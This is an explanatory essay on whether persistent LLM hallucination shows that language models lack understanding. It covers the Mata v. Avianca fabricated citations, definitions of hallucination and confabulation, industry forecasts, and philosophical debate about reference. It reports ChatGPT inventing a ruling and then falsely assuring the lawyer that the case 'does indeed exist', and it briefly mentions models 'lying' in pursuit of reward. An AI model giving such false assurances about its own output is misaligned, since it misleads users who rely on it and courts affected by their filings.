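# Persistent hallucination as evidence about whether language models understand

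## Hallucination and the dispute over understanding

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants that run on such models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false or invented things as fluently as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a problem that persists in even the most advanced models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists now also use it as evidence when they argue over whether a system that learns from text understands any of it.

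One well-documented case comes from a New York lawsuit in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for such a claim, and ChatGPT supplied several. The judge, Castel (2023), examined one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", in detail in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. It looked like a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, with a docket number, a citation to the law reports and a panel of three judges. The judges are real, but one of them sits on a different court, and the docket number and citation belong to other cases. The text begins with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then turns to Anish Varghese,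 a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. When Schwartz asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Schwartz later told the court that ChatGPT had been responding "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". Castel did not trust his shifting account of when he had realised this, but many people who deny that language models understand anything would accept the description. On their reading, the program had learned how judicial opinions sound and kept imitating them, producing the true parts and the false parts in the same way. The transcript fits that reading, but it also fits the reading of their opponents, who point to what the invented ruling got right. It put real appellate judges on the panel and discussed the treaty and the rule of bankruptcy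 law that the question was about. To them, the exchange looks more like a guess by a student who knows some law but not the case, and a student's bad guess is poor evidence that she cannot understand the words in it.

By early May 2026, Charlotin's public database listed 1,398 court decisions about AI-invented material. In February 2026, another judge of the same New York court entered a default judgment against a company whose lawyer had repeatedly filed invented citations. In one brief, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

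### How a model produces text

Nobody in the dispute contests how a model produces such an answer. Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next, written $P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

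The software can pick the most probable token every time. Chat assistants more often sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives an example. A model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and, with identical instructions, sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose (the figures are invented) that at the last letter the model gives "C" a probability of 0.7 and "D" a probability of 0.3. About three answers in ten will then be wrong, and nothing in their wording will show that the model gave "D" such a low probability.

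The model learns these probabilities in training. Developers show it a very large body of text, often trillions of words, and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token came next. The usual measure of error is $-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$ for the actual next token, averaged over the text. This measure has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts the same as a true one. A model can still lower its error by learning facts, because the true continuation is often the likely one. For example, most texts that contain "The capital of France is" continue with "Paris". Much of the dispute is about how much a system can learn about the world in this indirect way.

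This kind of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it, first on example prompts with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked, so that helpful, honest and harmless responses become more probable.

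A language model generates the abstention "I don't know" like any other string of tokens. It appears only if training has made it more probable than a confident answer to the same question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* cites a common explanation for invented answers, which is that training rewards fluent answering over well-judged abstention. Schwartz's prompts also favored an answer over abstention. He typed "show me more cases", and a reply that there were none would have been an unusual continuation.

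He had also assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". Some assistants now search the web or a document collection and add the results to the text that the model continues. That gives the model something to copy from, but the model still generates its answer token by token. Charlotin's database lists CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé, both legal research products, among the tools for cases from April 2026.

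### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed within a few years. In machine translation research around 2019, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, people used it for false statements about the world. Liu and colleagues, who trace this history, give an example of the confusion it causes. A model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on question answering would mark it as correct.

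Definitions of hallucination differ even when the source is fixed and tiny. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) applied three published schemes to sentences that a program might write from a restaurant record containing two facts, Italian food and low prices. For Dušek and Kasner, a hallucination occurs when the sentence does not follow from the record, and an omission when the record does not follow from the sentence. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Thomson and Reiter sort errors by what is wrong, such as a number, a name or some other word.

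| Sentence | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | word error |
| "a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | word error |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | no category |

Van Deemter objects that the columns disagree and that each groups together mistakes with different risks. Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same verdict to the vegetarian restaurant, which might exist, and the Norwegian one, which the record rules out. Ji and colleagues' scheme does not distinguish a sentence that only adds something from one that also omits something. Van Deemter proposes sorting outputs by logical consequence, according to whether a sentence is too weak for its input, too strong, logically independent of it, or in contradiction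 with it. But he concedes that this works only where there is an input to compare with. An answer to an open question put to a chatbot has to be judged by whether it is true in the world, and for something like a political essay he doubts that anyone can always settle that objectively.

Liu and colleagues try to repair the definition by making the standard explicit. An evaluator first states a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ for which source prevails when sources conflict. The evaluator then splits the output $y$ into separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each as true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim $c$ in $C(y)$ is false by that standard. For example, the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won the prize, even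 though the claim about Murakami's themes is true. This rule is more lenient in one respect than the older usage in summarisation, because a claim that the source doesn't address may be marked unknown, and unknown claims don't count as hallucinations.

A hallucination, defined broadly enough for most of the literature, is a fluent statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a paper, person, quotation or detail. The Varghese ruling is itself a fabrication, as are several of the decisions it cites. The text also places a real ruling, *In re PPI Enterprises*, in the Second Circuit, although the Third Circuit issued it. This is a false statement about something that exists, and a careless law clerk could have made the same mistake.

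Error is a wider category than hallucination. A model can choose a bad move in a game, leave out a restaurant's prices or write code that does not run, all without stating anything false. Being unfaithful to a supplied document also differs from stating something false, because the document can be wrong. A summary that silently corrects a wrong date, for example, is unfaithful but true. The dispute over understanding mainly concerns false statements about the world.

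Lying differs from all of these because it depends on the speaker's state of mind. A liar believes that what he says is false and wants the hearer to believe it. Van Deemter suggests that a formal logic of belief and intention could help here. He borrows the example of a man who misleads without saying anything false, by boasting of his permanent job and leaving out that the company is almost bankrupt. Applying such a logic to a chatbot requires specifying what the chatbot believes. People who think that models have no beliefs cannot call a false output a lie, but they can agree with the other side that it is a hallucination.

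### Confabulation

Some authors would drop the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories or explanations that a patient produces without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this word is kinder to people with mental illness, but acknowledges that many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Clinical confabulation partly resembles the Varghese case. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) builds on "provoked confabulation", in which a person answers a question without knowing the answer. In one of its examples, the question is about the contribution rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement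 account, and the reply invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals while keeping to the vocabulary of financial regulation.

"Confabulation" has problems of its own. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that language models resemble human confabulation in outward behaviour, because they fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Technical papers also give the word conflicting meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, so that another run may give a different one, as with sotorasib. The paper distinguishes this from mistakes learned from bad data, failures of reasoning and "lies" in pursuit of a reward. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a wrong answer that persists regardless of changes to how the model is run. Readers therefore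 need to know which meaning a reported confabulation rate uses. "Hallucination" is vaguer, but less misleading as a name for the whole class of errors.

### Deflationism, inflationism and three senses of understanding

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the two sides inflationism and deflationism. Inflationism holds that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism denies this. The definitions are lopsided because an inflationist needs only one kind of attribution to be correct, and can agree with a deflationist that models feel nothing and have minds quite unlike ours. Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, defend a modest inflationism of this sort.

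They also note that most authors argue about one capacity at a time. For hallucination, the relevant capacity is understanding language. Whether language models are conscious is a separate question. Deflationism about understanding is the view that language models do not understand what their words mean. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended this view in 2020. Inflationism about understanding is the view that at least some attributions of understanding to language models are correct. Anders Søgaard has argued for it.

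Millière and Buckner explain why knowledgeable people can reach opposite views about the same system. Some evidence concerns what goes into a model, namely its architecture, training objective and data. Other evidence concerns the trained model's behavior and internal processes. Which kind a person finds decisive depends on their prior commitments about meaning, which are often unstated. Bender and Koller argue from the first kind of evidence, since a system that learns from text alone has no contact with the things the text is about. Someone with a different theory of reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, may not think this matters.

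In this debate, "understanding" covers at least three abilities. The first is grasping what a sentence says, as shown by being able to paraphrase it, draw consequences from it and notice what would contradict it. The second is knowing whether the sentence is true. The third is knowing whether one knows, which is needed to judge when not to answer. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that scientists already treat whether models "know what they know" as a separate question from what models believe.

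Schwartz's case shows that a person can understand a text without knowing whether it is true, or recognizing that he does not know. He understood the summary of Varghese well enough to build an argument on it, but did not know that the case was invented. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Once he had looked for the full ruling and failed to find it, he had good reason to realize that he did not know whether the case was real, and Castel held that he had consciously avoided finding out. Neither his mistake nor his failure to check is evidence that he could not read English.

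The dispute is over whether one may reason about a model in the same way. The sentence that Varghese "does indeed exist" is false because of what those words mean to the people who read them, so a deflationist can call it false without granting that the model meant anything. Millière and Buckner ask the harder question of whether the states inside the model can be wrong. A state represents something only if it can be wrong about it, and a mere effect of some cause cannot be wrong. A fabrication directly shows only that the model failed to produce the truth on that occasion. To infer that it also failed to grasp the sentence, a deflationist needs a further premise, for instance that a system whose words refer to nothing cannot tell true sentences from false ones. An inflationist who points to well-judged confidence also needs a further premise, because a weather program can attach accurate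 probabilities to rain without grasping any sentence about it.

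## What each side predicted about fabrication

The premise that a system without reference cannot tell true sentences from false ones is one step in a longer argument. Written out in full, the deflationary argument runs:

1. A language model learns from linguistic form alone, that is, from strings of text.
2. Form alone does not connect words with the things they stand for, so the model's words have no reference.
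3. A system whose words have no reference cannot be sensitive to whether what it says is true.
4. Fabrication is therefore inherent in language models.

Few deflationists assert every step of the argument. Several of the best known reach the conclusion without mentioning reference, so a good reply about reference would not refute their arguments.

### Who asserts which premise

Bender and Koller supplied the first two premises in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors popularised the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings word forms together by probability, without reference to what they mean. Both papers focus more on meaning and the risks of large models than on how often models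 get facts wrong.

In 2023, Bender told the Associated Press that fabrication was unfixable and that language models "are designed to make things up" (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...*, 2023). When the result is correct, she added, "that is by chance". A charitable reading is that no part of the process is designed to ensure truth, so a correct answer depends on whether the training text happened to make the true continuation likely. She cannot have meant that correct answers are as random as coin tosses, because in the same interview she allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often.

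The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus states the third premise most bluntly, writing in *Humans versus Machines* that language models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood". He adds that they do not reason reliably, cannot check their own work, and produce true and false statements by the same process, statistically reconstructing which words are likely in a context. He argues that even perfect training data would leave some errors, because the process that lets a model generalise beyond its data also produces hallucinations. This argument does not rely on reference, so Marcus would presumably say the same of a model with cameras and hands if it generalised in the same way. His remedy is also a change in design, and he expects better results from a system that stores facts explicitly than from one in which facts are supposed to emerge from enough data.

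Marcus is also less dismissive of the idea that language models understand than his slogans suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits them with understanding. In his reply, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Marcus grants that one might attribute some shallow understanding to language models. He denies that they have deep understanding, by which he means a grasp of things like time, space and causality, and says they hallucinate because they lack it.

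The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar diagnosis in a June 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, which *Language Without Propositions* (2026) quotes. Pinker said that neural networks generalise by similarity, so they blend things that tend to go together, even when those particular things were never together. He thought the errors were systematic because nothing in the network corresponds to a proposition, the true-or-false claim that a whole sentence expresses.

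*Language Without Propositions* develops this remark into a theory. It argues that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, and that truth cannot constrain what they generate because a token on its own is neither true nor false. The paper calls this the truth representation problem. It distinguishes this from the truth source problem, in which training text and user prompts mix true and false claims without reliably marking which are which. Solving either problem would leave the other. For example, a model trained only on true sentences could still combine their parts into a false one. The paper compares the result with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The important difference, it argues, is that a bullshitter knows what truth is and could respect it, while a model has no concept of truth.

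Ackermann and Emanuilov come closest to asserting the whole argument. Their paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that things have meaning through their place in a life with a past, a future and practical concerns. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, relates tokens only to other tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that it therefore reproduces the relations in human language without the world those relations are about, and that this makes hallucination unavoidable.

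Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt that claims Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. They say a model may go along with the claim because the names and topics often occur together in text, even though Aristotle lived many centuries before Galileo. They concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, and that a model that makes it will often give the right dates when asked directly. They answer that later training and retrieval only add filters over an unchanged architecture, so errors resurface elsewhere.

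The model must always produce another token, but they are wrong to conclude that the architecture gives it no option to suspend, defer or abstain, because "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other. They also point out that post-training currently rewards complete answers over hesitation, but developers can change those rewards without changing the architecture.

A more formal version of the argument comes from Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. Let $h$ be a person's situation when she asks a question, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. Let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable written content in that situation, and let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set that a human reader would take from the model's output. The model is sound in situation $h$ if

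$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

and it hallucinates if its output contains even one proposition outside the human set. This is a test of support. A lucky guess can fail it while being true, and an error that the reliable sources share will pass.

Floridi and colleagues argue that people can check propositions against experience, whereas a model has only text that people have already connected to the world. They conclude that models get around the problem of grounding without solving it, and that hallucinations are intrinsic to the architecture. The inequality does not establish this by itself. If a model refused every question, $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ would be empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the model would be sound but useless. Any claim that hallucination is inevitable therefore has to be about models that answer questions.

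### Three conclusions under one name

Calling hallucination "inherent" can mean at least three things. The floor claim is that the hallucination rate can never reach zero. The trend claim is that scale and training will not greatly lower the rate. The indifference claim is that nothing in the model distinguishes its true statements from its false ones.

These claims are logically independent, though people often treat them as the same. Suppose a model hallucinates in 20% of its answers and developers halve the rate every year. After ten years it will be about 0.02%. The rate never reaches zero, so the floor claim holds, but the trend claim is badly wrong. Indifference is also compatible with steady improvement. A publisher can cut the errors in a telephone directory from one number in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but nothing in the directory will distinguish the remaining wrong numbers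 from the right ones. Conversely, errors can persist without indifference. A careful historian will make mistakes throughout her career, but she can often say which of her claims are shaky.

Of the three claims, only the indifference claim is closely relevant to whether models understand. The floor claim is also true of people, and some arguments for it do not depend on whether the system understands anything. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that small errors compound over a long answer.

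| Author | Floor claim | Trend claim | Indifference claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender, in O'Brien | yes | no, since tuning may help | yes, on the charitable reading of "by chance" |
| Marcus | yes, for the current design | no rate given | yes |
| Pinker | implied | not addressed | implied |
| *Language Without Propositions* | implied, for the current design | not addressed | yes |
| Ackermann and Emanuilov | yes | in part, since errors return in other forms | yes |
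| Floridi and colleagues | yes | no | not addressed |

The trend column has the fewest entries. Bender warned that once models improved, she expected the remaining errors to be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. Floridi and colleagues recommend better data, tools and verification to enlarge the set of situations in which a model is sound, which implies that they think the rate of fabrication can fall. Popular summaries of the dispute nevertheless often present deflationists as having predicted that models would not improve.

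In his predictions for 2025, which he reproduces in *Review of past predictions*, Marcus wrote that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". He was right, but he would have been right at almost any hallucination rate above zero.

### Forecasts that hallucination would end

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the most ambitious forecast in HackerNoon's *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*, shortly before the company released GPT-4 in March 2023. The interviewer, Craig Smith, had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it had correctly called him a journalist but credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever hoped to fix such errors with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses people's judgments of a model's responses. He saw "quite a high chance" that this approach would "address hallucinations completely"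 and expected to find out "pretty soon", though he set no deadline.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more cautious prediction with a more definite date. In New Delhi in June 2023, a professor who uses AI to invent recipes asked him about hallucinated ingredients. O'Brien reports that Altman said the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", which meant between December 2024 and June 2025. He did not promise that hallucination would stop, but he said people would no longer be talking about it.

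Also in June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* records the post and the argument that followed. Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast. He then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still goes wrong 20% of the time. If that report is accurate, Suleyman's forecast was much weaker than most readers would take it to be.

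Crovitz predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources to AI companies, and he expected commercial pressure and access to more reliable data to bring progress. In April 2024 a former Google researcher forecast that the problem would be solvable within a year, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). Bill Gates gave no date, but in a July 2023 blog post that O'Brien cites, he expected that models could learn over time to distinguish fact from fiction. His prediction contradicts the indifference claim more directly than the forecasts about rates do.

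Jensen Huang's statements changed the most. He runs Nvidia, which sells AI companies the chips they use to train and run their models. According to Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable*, he told reporters at one of the company's annual developer conferences that hallucination could be solved. He was more guarded in November 2024, when, according to ITC.ua (2024), he said that people could not yet fully trust AI's answers, that answers they could largely trust were a few years away, and that computing power had to keep growing in the meantime. By early February 2026, little more than a year later, he was telling CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating".

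The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* allows that Huang may have meant that models hallucinate much less than before. Taken literally, his claim is false, since any hallucination would contradict it. The best system in one demanding test from that period still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. That test used deliberately hard material, including niche research questions and legal cases, so 30% is not a typical rate for everyday use.

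As of October 2026, the dates for the forecasts by Altman, Suleyman, Crovitz and the former Google researcher have all passed. Most of the forecasts are too loosely worded to score easily. A problem can be "solvable" without having been solved, and a model can "begin to stop" inventing things without making much progress. Suleyman's 20% threshold can be tested, but the result depends on the questions. GPT-5 with web search would pass easily on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it scored 95.1%, but no system got below 20% on the harder test. Only Altman's prediction that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations plainly failed, since courts were still ruling on invented citations in 2026. Sutskever's forecast has no due date. More than three years later, developers have used human feedback on successive generations of models, but it has not completely removed hallucination.

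### Whether inflationism implied these forecasts

The persistence of hallucination would count against inflationists if they had to expect it to disappear, but a model that understands what it says may still invent things. For it to stop, at least two other conditions must hold: the model must know which of its statements are true, or at least when it does not know, and training must make it speak accordingly. As Schwartz's case showed, understanding alone does not provide that knowledge.

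Sutskever did argue from understanding. He told HackerNoon that to predict text well, a model has to learn about the processes in the world that produced it, so prediction leads to understanding. He also said that pre-trained models already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality. On this view, hallucination was a problem with the model's outputs rather than its knowledge, and human feedback would teach it which outputs were acceptable.

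This reasoning is weakest in cases like Smith's imaginary awards. A model can know how journalism works and what a prize is without knowing which prizes a particular journalist has won. To avoid inventing them, it must either have retained the fact from its training text or recognise that it does not know and say so. The persistence of such errors counts against Sutskever's combination of claims, but it does not show which of them was wrong. The model may lack the knowledge he credited it with, or it may have some internal sign of its ignorance that human feedback fails to bring out, and either could be true even if the model understands the word "award".

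The other forecasters gave no argument from understanding. Altman talked about a balance between creativity and accuracy, and said that a model would have to learn which of the two a user wanted. Huang relied on more computing power and on giving models longer to work on an answer. These were predictions about engineering, mostly from people with products to sell, and a deflationist could have made them without contradiction. Not everyone in the industry expected the problem to go away. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, a company that builds the models, came close to the floor claim when she told O'Brien that because models predict the next word, there would be "some rate" at which they did so inaccurately.

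Hinton's view is the clearest example of how inflationism is compatible with persistent confabulation. In a talk that Marcus transcribes, Hinton said that confabulations are "exactly what people do". Someone who thinks that people understand language and confabulate all the time has no reason to expect a machine to stop confabulating because it understands. Hinton's remark is not a forecast, however, and it sets no lower limit on how often future models will confabulate.

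Marcus objects that people do not confabulate in this way. ChatGPT once claimed that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he says he has never met a person who would make up something like that except as a joke. He suggests that the claim may have come from an illustrator called Gary Oswalt, who worked on *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, in which case the model mixed up fragments about two Garys. But patients with clinical confabulation do something similar, so Marcus's experience of healthy acquaintances may be too narrow a sample. He may still be right that the mechanism is different, but that would not mean inflationists had to predict an end to such errors.

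### What would have counted against each side

No test can refute the floor claim outright. If a model gives $n$ independent answers and none is wrong, then at 95% confidence its true error rate $p$ could still be as high as the value for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly $3/n$. After ten thousand correct answers, that limit is about 0.03%. This makes the floor claim a safe prediction, so its survival so far is weak evidence for the argument behind it.

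The trend claim is easier to test. A large and lasting fall in the fabrication rate on an unchanged set of questions would refute it, unless the model merely declined to answer more of them. Such a fall would not contradict Bender or Floridi and his colleagues, who never denied that the rate could fall. It would be more of a problem for Ackermann and Emanuilov, though they could attribute it to filters that hide an unchanged defect, as they do with Aristotle and Galileo. They also predict that models will fail on questions about time order and unfamiliar chains of cause and effect, such as why a television will not turn on after someone has spilled coffee on the remote control. If a model reliably answers new questions of this kind, that should count against them. If they attribute this success to filters too, it is hard to see how any of a model's answers could show them to be wrong.

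A signal in the model's confidence or internal activations that separates its true statements from its false ones would count against the indifference claim, provided the signal also works on subjects that researchers did not use to find it. Finding internal states that work like propositions would also weaken the position of Pinker and *Language Without Propositions*. Hallucination by itself cannot show that such states are missing, because a person who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia still has a proposition in mind.

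The opposite results would count against inflationists. Those who forecast an end to hallucination by a certain date would be wrong if the rate had not fallen to the level they named by then, and naming a level makes the forecast easier to test. The broader view, that it is sometimes correct to say a model understands, implies no particular rate. It would lose much of its support if models invented things as often about famous subjects as about obscure ones, if their confidence were unrelated to their accuracy, and if nothing inside them differed between true and false answers.

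## Whether missing reference explains fabrication

According to the deflationary argument, language models fabricate because their words don't refer to anything. This may be wrong, either because models' words do refer or because a lack of reference has little to do with why models state falsehoods.

### Whether a model's words refer

Bender and Koller illustrated their view with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people. When it sends the signal for "coconut", the word seems to mean something only to the person who receives it. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail once somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023),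 in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. These answers do not settle whether the models' words refer to anything, since a good enough imitation would produce them too.

Externalists about reference think that what a word refers to depends less on what is in the speaker's head than on the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, apply this view to models. They imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Mandelkern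 and Linzen think the difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence also got the name from those people.

They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Their argument requires a model to belong to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, and their only evidence for this is that models converse in fairly ordinary ways. They also consider the objection that a speaker must intend to use a name as others use it. They reply that this intention cannot demand much, because young children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community, but they leave open whether a model can have even this undemanding intention. Their closing example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English through a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.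 But Izzy is a human being with intentions, so his case shows only that isolation from the world does not prevent reference.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that the history of a word cannot fix its reference by itself. Externalists imagine a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since nobody on Earth has ever met XYZ. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every sample of water contains oxygen and the word's history leads back to both. Deferring to chemists does not help, because they use "water" for slightly different substances in different experiments. Names have a similar problem, since a chain of uses that leads back to Peano also leads back to his left hand. Ostertag notes that Saul Kripke,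 one of the founders of externalism, never relied on history alone, but also required each new user of a name to intend the same reference as the person they learned it from.

This is a good objection to the quick argument from history, but it is not an argument that models fail to refer. Ostertag allows that models' words refer if models have the required intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them.

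Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need the right sort of intentions behind them to have meaning, and that models have none. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", whatever her listeners thought. They argue that nothing in a model could fix meaning in this way. Text reaches the network as numbers for tokens, and many tokens are not meaningful units. Developers can train the same design on brain scans or protein structures, and the network cannot distinguish these from text. If it has intentions at all, they say, it intends to predict the next token.

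One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's supporting points is too strong. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning it has. This is true where the token enters the network, but later layers adjust the vector to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. So a model's vectors for "bat" can differ depending on whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a cluster is not an intention, and that nothing makes the cluster about animals rather than about the words that tend to occur near "bat".

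Some externalists think reference doesn't require intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a name used by a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model associates with the name, then a message to another Muhammad about his credit score would refer to the boxer. Confusing people who share a name is also a familiar kind of factual error. Marcus suggested that ChatGPT's claim about the pet chicken came from mixing up two people called Gary.

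Internalists about meaning hold that a word needs no link to the world, because it gets its meaning from the role of the associated concept in a person's reasoning. "And", for example, means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models could have some meaning in this way without reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, without meaning "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière object that coherence alone cannot pick out the network of related words that fits our world, since indefinitely many such networks are internally coherent. An invented paper can likewise be consistent with everything else in its field.

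Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that some models can refer. On their account, for a state inside a system to refer to something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. For example, evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so a cell of this kind misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge. In a later summary on the Brains Blog, they explain how a chat assistant could meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Post-training then rewards factual accuracy, among other things, and so preserves internal states that help the model give true answers.

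They are more tentative about base models, but suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. For example, networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the position of the pieces. They also stress that a system can have such states without understanding language or having a mind.

Their argument depends on what post-training rewards. If raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds right, post-training will preserve states that track what sounds right. Under the theory, those states would then have a different function, one with little connection to the world. The extent of this presumably varies by subject, since a rater can check a capital city more easily than a point of bankruptcy law.

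Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes the middle position that any reference models have is derivative, because they inherit it from people's dealings with the world through the language those people wrote. It seems reasonable to leave the question of reference there when explaining fabrication, because the step from missing reference to false statements has problems whoever is right about reference.

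### What a false statement presupposes

Suppose a model writes "Canberra was founded in 1850". The sentence is false, because Canberra dates from 1913. But it can be false only if "Canberra" refers to the Australian capital and the rest of the sentence makes a claim about that city. Ants that traced the same letters would not have made a false claim about Canberra. Inflationists can therefore argue that anyone who accuses a model of stating falsehoods seems to have granted already that its words refer. If they refer to nothing, the output is not false, and it is hard to see why anyone should call it a hallucination.

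Deflationists have a good reply: the reader supplies the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning". Someone who finds the ants' trail will naturally read it as if a competent English speaker had written it, and can then judge whether it is true on that reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation".

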